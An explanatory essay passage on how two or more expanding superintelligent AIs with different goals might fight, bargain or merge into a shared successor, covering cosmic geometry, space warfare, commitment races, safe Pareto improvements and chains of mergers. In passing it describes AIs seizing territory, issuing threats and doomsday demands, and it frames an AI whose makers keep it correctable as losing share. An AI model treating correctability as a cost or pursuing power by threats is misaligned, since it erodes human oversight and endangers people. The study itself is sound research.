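After they meet, both AIs keep expanding in other directions, and the younger one partly catches up. In the same example, by Olson's formulas, the older AI ends up with about 4 times as much territory as the younger at an expansion speed of half the speed of light, 9 times as much at three-quarters, and 25 times as much at nine-tenths. Olson concluded that the advantage of starting first becomes extreme above about three-quarters of the speed of light. The distance between the AIs' starting points matters much less. Moving the older one's from just outside our supercluster of galaxies to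 8 billion light-years away changes the younger one's final volume by less than a factor of 2 over a wide range of speeds.

Different expansion speeds would make the two AIs more unequal. If they started at the same time but one expanded at half the speed of light and the other at a quarter, the faster one would have twice the radius and eight times the volume when they met. Hanson and colleagues listed varying speeds as one refinement that a more realistic model might include.

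Two AIs with the same technology could easily differ in size by a factor of 5 or 25. If the odds of victory were proportional to territory, an AI with 27 times as much territory as its rival would have a 96% chance of winning. If a war would destroy 20% of the matter, Nash's rule would then give the smaller AI about 13% of the total.

### Strength at the frontier

The odds might not follow territory so closely, because most of the larger AI's matter is too far from the border to be of any use in the early stages of a war. In the example, suppose that both AIs have developed their territory equally. The older AI's advantage depends on how much of each side's territory is close enough to send help:

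| Distance from the meeting point | Older AI's territory compared with the younger's | Longest journey at half the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.375 billion light-years | 1.15 times as much | 0.75 billion years |
| Up to 0.75 billion light-years | 1.4 times as much | 1.5 billion years |
| Up to 1.5 billion light-years | 3 times as much | 3 billion years |
| All territory | 27 times as much | 9 billion years |

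So the two are almost evenly matched at first. The older AI could use its full advantage only in a war lasting billions of years, and the younger could use that time to fortify. The journey times in the table are also too short, because they leave out the expansion of space. By Olson's figures, even light leaving today can never reach a place more than about 16.7 billion light-years away. If the older AI expanded at half the speed of light, its territory would eventually be more than 19 billion light-years across, so help from the far side might never arrive.

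Orders, like reinforcements, would take too long to arrive. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) examines the point at which parts of one civilisation can no longer exchange messages. Long before that point, the machines at the border would have to decide for themselves whether to fight or merge. They could see the other AI's home region, but only as it was hundreds of millions or even billions of years earlier, and they could not check its distant colonies.

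The two AIs therefore have to choose what to count as power. Terms based on the forces near the border would be close to equal, while terms based on everything each AI owns would heavily favour the older one. An agreement that covered only the border region could reasonably use the balance of forces there. If the merger covered both AIs' entire territories, the older AI would give up control of 27 times as much matter as the younger, and would have little reason to accept an equal weight for thumbtacks. It would do better to keep its interior and fight for the border region, even if it lost that fight.

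### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

The essay *Colder Wars* argues that attackers have the advantage between stars. An enemy could push an asteroid or a small moon towards a planet at a large fraction of the speed of light. The attack could come from any direction and would be nearly there by the time the defenders saw it. Breaking up the object would not help much, because the pieces would keep moving towards the planet with almost the same total energy.

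Nuclear powers deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work in space, because the victim may not know whom to blame. American investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to its makers from the isotopes in its fallout. But an attacker could use a comet from the victim's own outer solar system, or steal one from a third party.

The essay notes that defenders have some advantages, since they can dig deep shelters, use oceans to absorb the heat from lasers, and watch for ships with large telescopes. But an asteroid with its own lasers could use some of the same protection, and it only has to survive until it hits. The essay leaves open which side would win, and assumes from then on that the attacker does.

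The argument is strongest for civilisations that live on a few planets. Losing one planet would barely affect an AI spread across millions of galaxies. Blame is also easier to assign when two AIs know of no other neighbours, because each has only one suspect.

In March 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that reaches the opposite conclusion for wars between galaxies. Millidge considered two civilisations with equally advanced technology, each using all the energy of its own galaxy. To favour the attacker, Millidge assumed the galaxies were as close as the Milky Way and Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years apart. Only three kinds of weapon seem possible under known physics.

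The first is a laser powered by all the stars in a galaxy, which could deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth in microseconds. The beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could predict where stars and planets would be by then, but not habitats that change course at random, so a careful defender would take hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of such habitats.

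Fast projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. But one travelling at 90% of the speed of light gives the defender more than 250,000 years of warning if the defender sees the launch, and decades or centuries even if nobody notices it until it is inside the galaxy. The defender can make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. This takes far less energy than the attacker spent on the launch.

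The third weapon, an invasion fleet, would have to carry fuel all the way to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would give away its position for thousands of years. Wiblin concluded that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them by staying at home than by invading.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to Millidge's physics but accepts that the main conclusion may survive. The largest objection is that Millidge's estimate of how much a laser beam spreads over such distances is off by ten orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, an attacker would need optics nearly 2 million kilometres wide to keep infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre focused on an Earth-sized target in Andromeda. Correcting the error would strengthen the case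 for defence, because harder aiming is mainly a problem for the attacker.

A reader commenting on Wiblin's talk raised a more serious objection, which applies when the AIs are unequal. A civilisation with a lead of a billion years might control so much more energy that it could overwhelm any defence by numbers alone. Olson's geometry makes such a gap in resources plausible, although much of the larger AI's matter would be very far away. Another reader doubted that such advanced civilisations would still rely on lasers, bullets and rockets. Unknown weapons could favour either side.

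The two analyses differ partly because they consider different distances. Across a few light-years, an attacker's information about its target is only years old, so random changes of course protect the target much less than they would between galaxies, where the information is millions of years old. Olson expected galaxies shared by two AIs to be rare, because an AI could probably settle a whole galaxy in less time than it takes to travel to the next one. If so, most of the border would run through the empty space between galaxies, where Millidge's argument applies.

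Even there, galaxies that an AI had only just settled might not yet have defences. The temptation to attack would be greatest at these outposts, soon after the two AIs met. Some attacks would not need weapons. Tegmark described an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a civilisation broadcasts a message that tricks others into building a machine that takes them over. This would work best against a young civilisation that had not learned to distrust such messages.

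### What each answer does to the proposal

If defence is much stronger, neither AI can conquer the other, so one condition for a merger holds. But a merger is also less necessary, because the border between them would be stable and each AI could keep its own goal behind it. Merging could still let them make better use of matter and devote fewer resources to defence. Those resources could be considerable, since Wiblin noted that scattered, moving habitats use energy less efficiently than structures built around stars. A merged AI could return to building around stars only if it did not expect to meet anyone else.

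Strong defence would also change the terms of a merger, because if the AIs failed to agree, they would end in a standoff, with each keeping whatever it reached first. The split would therefore depend on territory instead of the odds of victory. In the example at half the speed of light, it would be about 80–20 in favour of the older AI. The younger AI would be safe, but it could no longer use the threat of a destructive war to bargain.

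The opposite problem arises when attack is strong. Suppose two evenly matched AIs would destroy 20% of the matter in a war, and whoever strikes first has a 90% chance of winning. Striking first would then give either AI an expected 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the original matter. No division can give both that much, so each has a reason to attack while it can still strike first. Both could accept an equal split only if the first to strike won no more than 62.5% of the time. A completed merger would remove the danger, but the AIs would first have to negotiate it. Even if they were just one light-year apart, an offer and its reply would take two years, and the AI that received the offer could instead fire a laser that would arrive as soon as a reply could.

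If attack is stronger than defense, the threat of retaliation could reduce the danger. *Colder Wars* suggests that a star system could keep a hidden fleet that takes revenge if a regular signal from home stops. If both AIs had forces that would survive a first strike, neither could win without heavy losses, and a war might be so destructive that even an AI certain to lose it could bargain for nearly half the matter. Both would also have to keep their fleets ready for as long as they stayed separate, so they would have more reason to merge than two AIs with secure borders.

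## Why might capable AIs still fail to reach a deal?

Two evenly matched AIs could still go to war even if they were able to inspect each other and willing to change their goals. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) asks whether AIs capable enough to start a destructive conflict would also be capable enough to avoid it. It lists values handshakes among the reasons for optimism, but concludes that even very capable AIs might sometimes fight at a loss to both. One cause is broken promises, which a reliable handover would prevent. Hidden information and incompatible demands are harder to deal with, and a few kinds of goal leave nothing to bargain over.

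### Hidden strength

Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of the matter, but the paperclip AI, A, does not know how strong the thumbtack AI, B, is. A strong B would win 60% of the time and a weak B 20% of the time, so fighting is worth 48% of the matter to a strong B and 16% to a weak one. A makes a single final offer. An offer of just over 48% would satisfy B either way and leave A with about 52%. An offer of just over 16% would satisfy a weak B and leave A with about 84%. A strong B would reject that offer and fight, and the war would be worth only 32% to A.

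If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth about 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.71 to it. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-four chance of war. It would do the same as long as it thought the chance that B is strong was below about 62%. A strong B would want to warn A, but a weak B would give the same warning, so A has no reason to believe it.

The problem often disappears if B can prove how strong it is. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 60%, 40% or 20%. If it is 60%, B proves it to get a better offer. A then knows that a silent B has at most a 40% chance, so a B with a 40% chance also gains by proving it. Only a B with a 20% chance has nothing to gain from proving it, so A can infer that a silent B has a 20% chance.

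Unravelling can fail if proof takes too many resources, if A is unsure whether B is able to prove anything, or if the proof would also reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gave an example of the last kind. B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but would lose more than that by attacking the wrong one, so A will not guess. Inspectors measuring B's strength would also find the weak point.

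Suppose the sneak attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.10. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers it 48% and then attacks the weak point, leaving B with 0.38. If B keeps the inspectors out, war gives it 0.48. So B keeps them out, A makes its low offer, and they fight.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B discloses its secrets only to an AI that has already bound itself not to misuse them. A might commit not to exploit the weak point and to give B 58% if B is strong. Against a strong B, A then gets 0.42 instead of the 0.32 it would expect from war, and B gets 0.58 instead of 0.48. Before A knows how strong B is, the commitment raises A's expected result from 0.71 to about 0.74, provided that A still offers a weak B only 16%. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents who can make conditional disclosures and commitments like these always have an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted.

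They also designed a program to carry this out. It simulates the other side's program to check whether that program will disclose its information and cooperate. But the other program may be simulating it in turn, which could go on forever. To end this regress, the program has a small probability of disclosing and cooperating without checking, though this lets a cheating program exploit it occasionally. The programs must also be unable to tell whether they are running inside a simulation, because otherwise one could cooperate in simulations and cheat in reality.

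Clifton and colleagues describe another version, in which each AI makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. A's copy could learn everything about B's weak point and tell A only that B has a 60% chance of winning. Both AIs would need to be sure that no other information could leave the place where the copies met.

Supporters of mergers suggest that the successor could examine the AIs' secrets. If A claims to have a secret weapon, B can help build a successor that gives paperclips a larger share if the weapon is real. Critics reply that B might reveal its own secrets by showing A how the successor works, and that even mentioning a weapon could help B guess what it is. They add that the weapon might be a way to corrupt the successor. They conclude that the AIs would need a neutral judge with control of both sides' resources before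 they could negotiate, which would already require most of a merger.

This is less circular than it sounds, because the two AIs could agree on a rule, such as Nash's, and let the successor work out the numbers after inspecting them both. A weak AI might prefer to negotiate a fixed share, but by the unravelling argument, refusing such a rule would suggest that it was weak.

Clifton and colleagues expect disclosure to be hardest for early AIs. An AI might be able to start a war before it understood its own workings well enough to show others what it would do. Redesigning itself to be easier to inspect might also take time it could not spare while rivals were catching up. AIs that had been expanding for millions of years would probably have overcome these difficulties. However, finding out how hard a civilisation of many galaxies would fight might require simulations that use a lot of resources,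 and the other side would still have to check that the simulations were accurate.

### Commitment races

Even if the AIs keep no secrets from each other, they have to choose among many deals that are all better than war. In the standard example, where A has a 60% chance of winning, both sides do better than war if A gets a share between 48% and 68%. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this gives each AI a reason to bind itself to a hard demand before the other does. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in to a demand it cannot change if fighting would be worse. It will also make such demands if it expects others to give in.

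Suppose A can commit to fighting unless it gets 67%, and B can commit to fighting unless it gets 51%. If neither commits, they agree on Nash's 58–42 split.

| | B waits | B commits to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 58%, B gets 42% | A gets 49%, B gets 51% |
| A commits to 67% | A gets 67%, B gets 33% | War, worth 48% to A and 32% to B |

This is a game of chicken. By committing, either AI gains nine percentage points if the other waits and loses only one if the other has committed too. Each AI therefore does better to commit unless it thinks the other is more than 90% likely to commit. If each puts that chance at 80%, both commit and they go to war, although neither has misjudged the other's strength or miscalculated.

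An AI wins such a race if the other AI learns of its commitment before making its own, so the one that commits earlier does not necessarily win. Two AIs in different galaxies could each commit millions of years before they meet. Kokotajlo imagined two that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the earlier case where only half the matter can become thumbtacks, A could insist on two-thirds by one standard and B on half by the other, each believing it was only defending itself.

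Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence may not avoid this problem just by foreseeing it. The AIs would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. Humans rarely get into such extreme standoffs, but they cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, as an AI might by editing its code.

A more cautious AI could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has already made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni (2026) points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an opponent that knows about this exception can exploit it by making a high demand. An AI that foresees this may leave out the exception. Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of backup procedures, so that if the AIs' commitments clash, they try a second round of bargaining, and so on. The AIs could then enter the same race over the rules of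 the second round.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. If both AIs commit without simulating each other, neither can influence the other by committing first, but their demands may still be incompatible.

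Poor visibility can have a similar effect. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that a first mover loses its advantage if the second mover's observations are even slightly noisy. In such a model, if B expects A to demand 58% and sees signs of a demand for 67%, it can attribute the difference to noise, so A has little reason to commit. But the inspection technology that lets two AIs trust a successor would also let them see each other's commitments clearly, which would restore the advantage of moving first and make a merger harder to agree on.

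Yudkowsky thought that only foolish agents would get caught in these races. Under his proposal about fairness, an AI accepts unfair demands just rarely enough that nobody gains by making one early. But this assumes that the other AI will respond to the incentive. It might instead adopt the same kind of policy and punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, in the hope that its opponent will adjust. Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was not sure that it has a good solution even in theory. He could see what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game but not how to turn that into a general decision theory.

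### Making failure less destructive

AIs that cannot be sure of avoiding a clash could still agree to make it less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied players who send representatives to bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that cannot leave any player worse off, and the players can make it without predicting how the representatives will bargain. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it more generally. For every pair of programs *p* that the players might have used, each player must do at least as well under the changed pair *f*(*p*) as under *p*, and for some *p* at least one player must do better.

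One example is a simulated war. The AIs make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if the demands clash, they simulate the war instead of fighting it and honour the result. In the table above, a clash would then be worth 60% to A and 40% to B instead of 48% and 32%. The AIs only have to agree that destroying a fifth of the matter helps neither of them, and can still disagree about what is fair. As with a lottery, they would need a way to stop the loser from backing out.

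DiGiovanni applies the same idea to a negotiation over a successor's values. One AI demands half of the values whatever happens, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it does not get them. Both could keep their demands but add a clause under which, if the talks fail and the other side has the same clause, each will try to seize power without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but the conflict would not destroy everything.

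Surrogate goals are an older proposal for reducing the harm from threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. Suppose B might threaten to burn paperclips. A builds a successor that hates something harmless, such as a computer simulation of clouds, slightly more than it hates losing those paperclips. B then does better by threatening to simulate clouds. If the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, the paperclips survive. The successor has to give in to the new threats as often as A would have to the old ones. If it gave in less often, B would go back to threatening paperclips, and if it gave in more often, A would have made itself easier to exploit.

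These arrangements can encourage harder bargaining. With a simulated war in the bottom right corner of the table, each AI does better by committing to a hard demand, whatever the other does. Both therefore commit and simulate the war, and B gets an expected 40%, less than the 42% it would have had if both had waited. If one AI raises its demand because it expects a simulated war, but its opponent won't take part in one, a real war becomes more likely.

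DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence, which is stricter, requires the AI to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An AI that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected no safety net, meets only participation independence. Researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

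The AIs might also disagree about how to replace conflict, with one proposing a simulated war and the other a coin flip. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found a partial answer. Each AI accepts only replacements that leave its opponent no better off than if the opponent had given in completely, so the opponent cannot gain by causing a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that if everyone adopts these strategies, each side gets at least as much as in the peaceful deal it likes least. If both AIs demand 60% and a war would destroy everything, each is sure of at least 40%. The guarantee is worth much less with the extreme demands in the table, since an AI that gave in completely would be only one percentage point better off than in a war.

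The proof assumes that the AIs commit independently of each other, and that neither expects that an opponent who opts out will bargain harder against those who take part. Each must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arose. DiGiovanni reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers its safety net unconditionally, which lets other AIs exploit it. An AI probably also has to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, and it could not adopt one if its makers had forbidden every change to its values. AIs that expect to meet strangers would therefore have to prepare long before the meeting, and a crude early commitment could permanently rule out better arrangements.

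### Goals that leave nothing to bargain over

Everything so far assumes that some deal is better than war for both sides. Spite can remove that assumption. Suppose each AI values its own share of the matter but subtracts *k* times the other's share. In the standard example, the width of the bargaining range is then

0.2 × (1 − *k*) / (1 + *k*)

Without spite, the range of deals that both AIs prefer to war is 20 percentage points wide. If each AI minds the other's share half as much as it values its own (*k* = 0.5), the range narrows to just under 7 points. At *k* = 1 it vanishes, because each AI then cares only about the difference between the two shares. Mild spite is dangerous mainly because it makes the other problems worse. With a range of 7 points, it takes a smaller misjudgement of strength, or a demand that is too high by a smaller amount, to cause a war.

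Spite can also get an AI a better deal. If only A is spiteful, with *k* = 1, it will not accept less than 58%, and Nash's rule gives it 63% instead of 58%. Clifton and colleagues warn that training could produce spiteful AIs by accident. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can win by lowering its opponent's score, even if it lowers its own somewhat. An AI that had developed without rivals would have had less opportunity to learn this.

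Directly opposed goals are rarer. The thumbtack AI is merely indifferent to paperclips. But if B wanted to destroy exactly as many paperclips as A wanted to make, U₂ would equal −U₁, and the weighted sum would reduce to (2*w* − 1) × U₁. A successor would serve only A if *w* were above a half, serve only B if it were below, and care about nothing if it were exactly a half.

An AI might also prefer punishing its opponent forever to accepting any settlement but its favourite. Two such AIs with different favourites would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to commit. Clifton and colleagues think goals this extreme are unlikely, but they cite a model by Abreu and Sethi in which inflexible bargainers can survive among more rational ones if being rational has a disadvantage.

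### Do smarter minds cooperate better?

Dai had a general reason to expect AIs to overcome such obstacles. Biological evolution explored only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will eventually explore much more of it and find minds far better than humans at coordinating. Because coordination is a large competitive advantage, those minds should spread.

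A critic replied that, in evolution, an organism does even better by benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing than by cooperating, which is one way that evolutionary game theorists explain aggression. A wider range of minds would also contain better exploiters. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, as when two AIs build a successor together. That is a good answer to the problem of free riders, since an AI that contributes nothing can be left out. It is a weaker answer for two AIs that would both honour a deal but have committed themselves to different terms.

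Past improvements in coordination did not bring general peace. European powers divided Africa among themselves more or less peacefully, to the ruin of less coordinated peoples, but still fought each other afterward. Better coordinated groups may face harder problems because their world is larger and more complicated.

Part of the disagreement is about what usually stops people from cooperating. Dai thought it was mostly the difficulty of enforcing deals. Academics, for example, chase publications because those are easier to reward than work on the most important problems. Someone else offered cases where the obstacle seems to be the bargaining itself: two children who want the same toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. If Dai is right, AIs that can build a trustworthy successor have solved most of the problem. But if bargaining is the main obstacle, they still have to agree on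 terms before they can build one.

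## What mix of values would spread across the cosmos?

After two AIs merge, the agent they form can merge with the next AI it meets. Dai suggested that this might continue until a single agent remained. The weight of each original goal in that agent's utility function would depend on the order of the mergers as well as on each AI's strength.

### A chain of mergers

Consider three equally strong AIs, A, B and C, whose goals are to make paperclips, thumbtacks and staples respectively. Assume that a war would destroy nothing and that each merger divides the matter according to the two sides' chances of winning. (The merged AI might need a lottery to achieve this division, because a goal's weight in the merged utility function can differ from the share of matter it receives.) Suppose A and B merge first, on equal terms. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the merged AI has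 a two-thirds chance of beating C, so it gets two-thirds of the matter and each of the three goals ends up with a third. Any other order of mergers gives the same result.

The order of merging matters if an AI's odds of winning rise faster than its strength. Suppose the odds follow the square of strength. The AI that A and B form has a strength of 2 against C's 1, so its odds are 4 to 1 and it gets 80% of the matter. Paperclips and thumbtacks then get 40% each and staples get 20%. If ten equal AIs joined one at a time this way, the first two goals would end up with 30% each, the third with 15% and the tenth with just over 1%. The first two would never fall below 27% each, however many more joined. C's best response would be to merge with a fourth AI first. If the two pairs were equally strong when they merged, each of the four goals would get 25%.

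Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found the same dependence in a model of three rivals. Two of them ally against the third only if contests have increasing returns, and the allies tend to be the two weaker ones.

Merging first is less attractive if war would be destructive. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the matter. Nash's rule splits the 20% saved by avoiding war equally between the bargainers, and A and B count as one bargainer after they merge. If the odds of winning are proportional to strength, C would get about 37% and A and B only 32% each, so A and B would do better to stay separate until all three could bargain together. Under the square rule, A and B still benefit from merging first, since they get 37% each and C gets 26%.

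Under the square rule with no destruction, two of the three AIs could always gain by rejecting a three-way division and making their own deal. Any pair can expect 80% of the matter by merging first, and giving every pair that much would take 120% of the matter. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, describes a related model by the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook, in which any group of countries with more than half of all resources can seize the rest. In that model, the only division that no group would want to overturn is one where a single country holds exactly half.

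This instability would encourage AIs to merge in a hurry. An AI that expects 40% from merging first and 20% from merging last would accept a merger it hadn't checked, even with an almost 50% chance of getting nothing. But an AI that expects to grow faster than its neighbours has a reason to wait. Tomasik compared the choice to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

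### Would the chain end in one agent?

Human alliances suffer from problems that a merger would remove. Bloch says allies have less reason to fight hard than a lone fighter, because they must share the prize, may have to fight each other for it afterwards, and can each leave the work to the other. Economists call this the paradox of alliance formation. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) modelled three power-holders in an authoritarian state and found that two may still join forces even when they foresee turning on each other after they win. Two AIs that had truly merged would not expect to fight each other afterwards.

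Bloch's survey also gives Dai's prediction some support. In models where any coalition can form, a coalition of everyone often does, because it is the only one that wastes no resources on conflict. Bloch adds that economists then have to explain why universal peace does not always prevail.

The expansion of the universe puts some regions permanently out of each other's reach, so no chain of mergers could include them all. Even among AIs within reach of each other, one may meet others at several borders long before news of one meeting can reach another. Suppose B lies between A and C, and its two borders are a billion light-years apart. B's machines merge on equal terms with A at one border and with C at the other. If the two resulting AIs later merge equally, B's goal gets half the total and the other two get a quarter each, because B has used its whole strength in both negotiations. A and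 C could prevent this by counting only half of B's strength at each border. With odds proportional to strength, all three goals would then get a third.

Tomasik considered an alternative in which every galaxy contains all the factions in the same proportions, so that they could keep each other in check and do most of their bargaining locally. But a war in one galaxy might eliminate a faction there, and factions in distant galaxies might be unable to find out or do anything about it.

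A single agent is a plausible outcome if the AIs begin on one planet and merge before they expand. For AIs that begin in different galaxies, a patchwork seems more likely, where the merged AI in each region pursues a mixture of the goals of the AIs that met there.

### Goals that do well

A goal that needs few resources can do very well in any compromise. Suppose two AIs are evenly matched, and one wants as many paperclips as possible while the other would be completely satisfied with 1% of the matter. If war would destroy 20% of the matter, Nash's rule gives the second AI its 1% and leaves 99% for paperclips. Both get nearly everything they want, whereas two AIs that both wanted as much matter as possible would get half each.

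A modest goal, such as preserving one planet, also survives a long chain of mergers. If preserving the planet takes a trillionth of the matter, and the successor values this as much as a whole universe of paperclips before applying weights, then a weight of one in a billion on preservation is more than enough to protect the planet. But most of the matter still goes to goals that can always use more, so the typical galaxy would be used for those.

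Forethought applies this point to human values. Most people today want things that a modest amount of wealth can buy. Once they are enormously rich, their remaining desires may be for things that are twice as good with twice the resources, and they will compete for galaxies with everyone else who has such goals. People with altruistic goals may be more likely than others to want resources on that scale. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand were altruistic in the relevant way, such people might make up one in a hundred of those whose goals always benefit from more resources.

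Goals also do well if the same matter can satisfy more than one of them. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, compete with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If they fight, each side has an even chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, so its expected value is 50. They could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both do better than by fighting.

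The advantage of sharing matter can grow with the number of goals. Suppose each additional goal that the same matter serves reduces the value of all of them by a tenth. If ten goals shared all the matter, each would reach about 39% of its maximum value, compared with 10% if the matter were divided equally. With 35 goals, dividing the matter would be slightly better than sharing all of it, although groups of nine or ten could still gain by sharing within each group.

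Forethought lists other differences that make trade possible, such as preferences about place, time and risk. An impatient AI might give up distant galaxies for nearby stars it can use at once. Patient AIs would then end up with more of the later universe.

The ability to merge is an advantage. In the example with the square rule, an AI that can merge only after the others have merged, perhaps because its makers insist on being able to correct it, gets 20% instead of 40%. This loss has nothing to do with what its goal is.

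### Goals that do badly

An AI whose goal requires the whole universe cannot achieve it if some regions are out of reach. If the goal requires everything within reach, the AI can succeed only by winning a lottery against every other AI it meets. In a lottery among ten equal AIs, it has a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise fails completely.

How well a goal of forbidding something fares depends on how many others want that thing. Suppose C wants no thumbtacks to exist and is otherwise indifferent. A universe of paperclips is perfect for both A and C. If A and C merge first and the square rule applies, their successor can expect to get 80% of the matter against B. Filling it with paperclips gives A and C each 80% of what they want, twice what A and B would each have got by merging first in the earlier example. Forethought warns of a similar problem with majority rule, since a majority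 might ban something that matters little to it but a lot to a minority.

But if C wants to forbid every manufactured object, A and B have reason to merge without C. Tomasik notes that people can become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when somebody offers them money, and more willing when the other side gives up something sacred too. AIs with several prohibitions might likewise exchange one for another.

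Directly opposed goals can also cancel out. Suppose one AI wants thumbtacks, and another wants paperclips and no thumbtacks. A successor that gives equal weight to making and preventing thumbtacks would make only paperclips. The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed something like this for charities that campaign for and against gun control. Instead of spending equal amounts opposing each other, they could give that money to a cause they both support. The thumbtack AI would refuse such a deal because it does not value paperclips and so would gain nothing.

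Competition before the mergers could eliminate values that don't help an AI compete. The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, discusses an older worry of Alexander's that AIs, which can copy themselves very quickly, may compete for resources until those that use any on other values lose to those that don't. If two AIs double in size a hundred times, and one uses 1% of its resources before each doubling on something it enjoys, it ends up 37% as large as the other. Under the square rule, it would have a 12% chance of winning a war between them. Merging could end this competition among the members, but the merged goal would contain only the values that had survived until then.

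### How much value would a compromise capture?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks when bargaining among people with different moral views would produce a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value possible under the correct moral view. The essay assumes that only a minority, perhaps as few as one in a million people, hold that view and act on it. The answer depends mainly on whether value has an upper limit, how heavily bad things count against good ones, and whether anyone carries out threats.

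| The correct moral view | Mostly-great future if a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats | Mostly-great future if nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit, and bad things count about as much as good things | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a limit, and bad things count for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a limit, and good and bad things count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
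| Value has no limit, and bad things count about as much as good things | Plausible only if the view can share resources with others | Plausible only if the view can share resources with others |
| Value has no limit, and bad things count for much more | Unlikely | Plausible only if the view can share resources with others |

A small amount of harm can outweigh a large amount of good. If AIs use 99% of the matter well and 1% to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counts a hundred times as much as a unit of good, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. Forethought adds that people with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

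A completed merger removes threats between its members, since they no longer have separate goals. It does not undo any effect that earlier threats had on its terms, and the successor can still exchange threats with AIs outside the merger.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. According to Forethought, arguments like these raised his estimate, but only to between 5% and 10%.

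### Are slightly wrong values nearly worthless?

The estimate depends on how valuable a universe shaped by nearly humane goals would be. Writers on AI risk use the term value fragility for the claim that a future optimised very hard for one set of values will be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. Forethought makes this plausible with an example. People who think wellbeing consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of satisfied preferences agree today that good health is important. With unlimited technology, the first group might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second group would see little value in them.

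It is less clear that this happens with milder optimisation, or with goals that differ only a little. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness might still do much that people would welcome. Nobody has convincingly explained how a balance of power among many AIs would protect against extreme outcomes, though some people expect it to. If every AI has the wrong goal, dividing the universe among them could produce paperclips in one region and staples in another.

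The disagreement greatly affects how much a merger would be worth to people. Suppose 100 equally strong AIs merge, one with exactly humane values and 99 with nearly right values, and each goal gets 1% of the matter. If nearly right values are worthless and value is proportional to matter, the universe has 1% of its potential value. If nearly right values are a fifth as good as the right ones, it has about 21%, almost all of it from the 99 AIs.

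### People without a share in the merger

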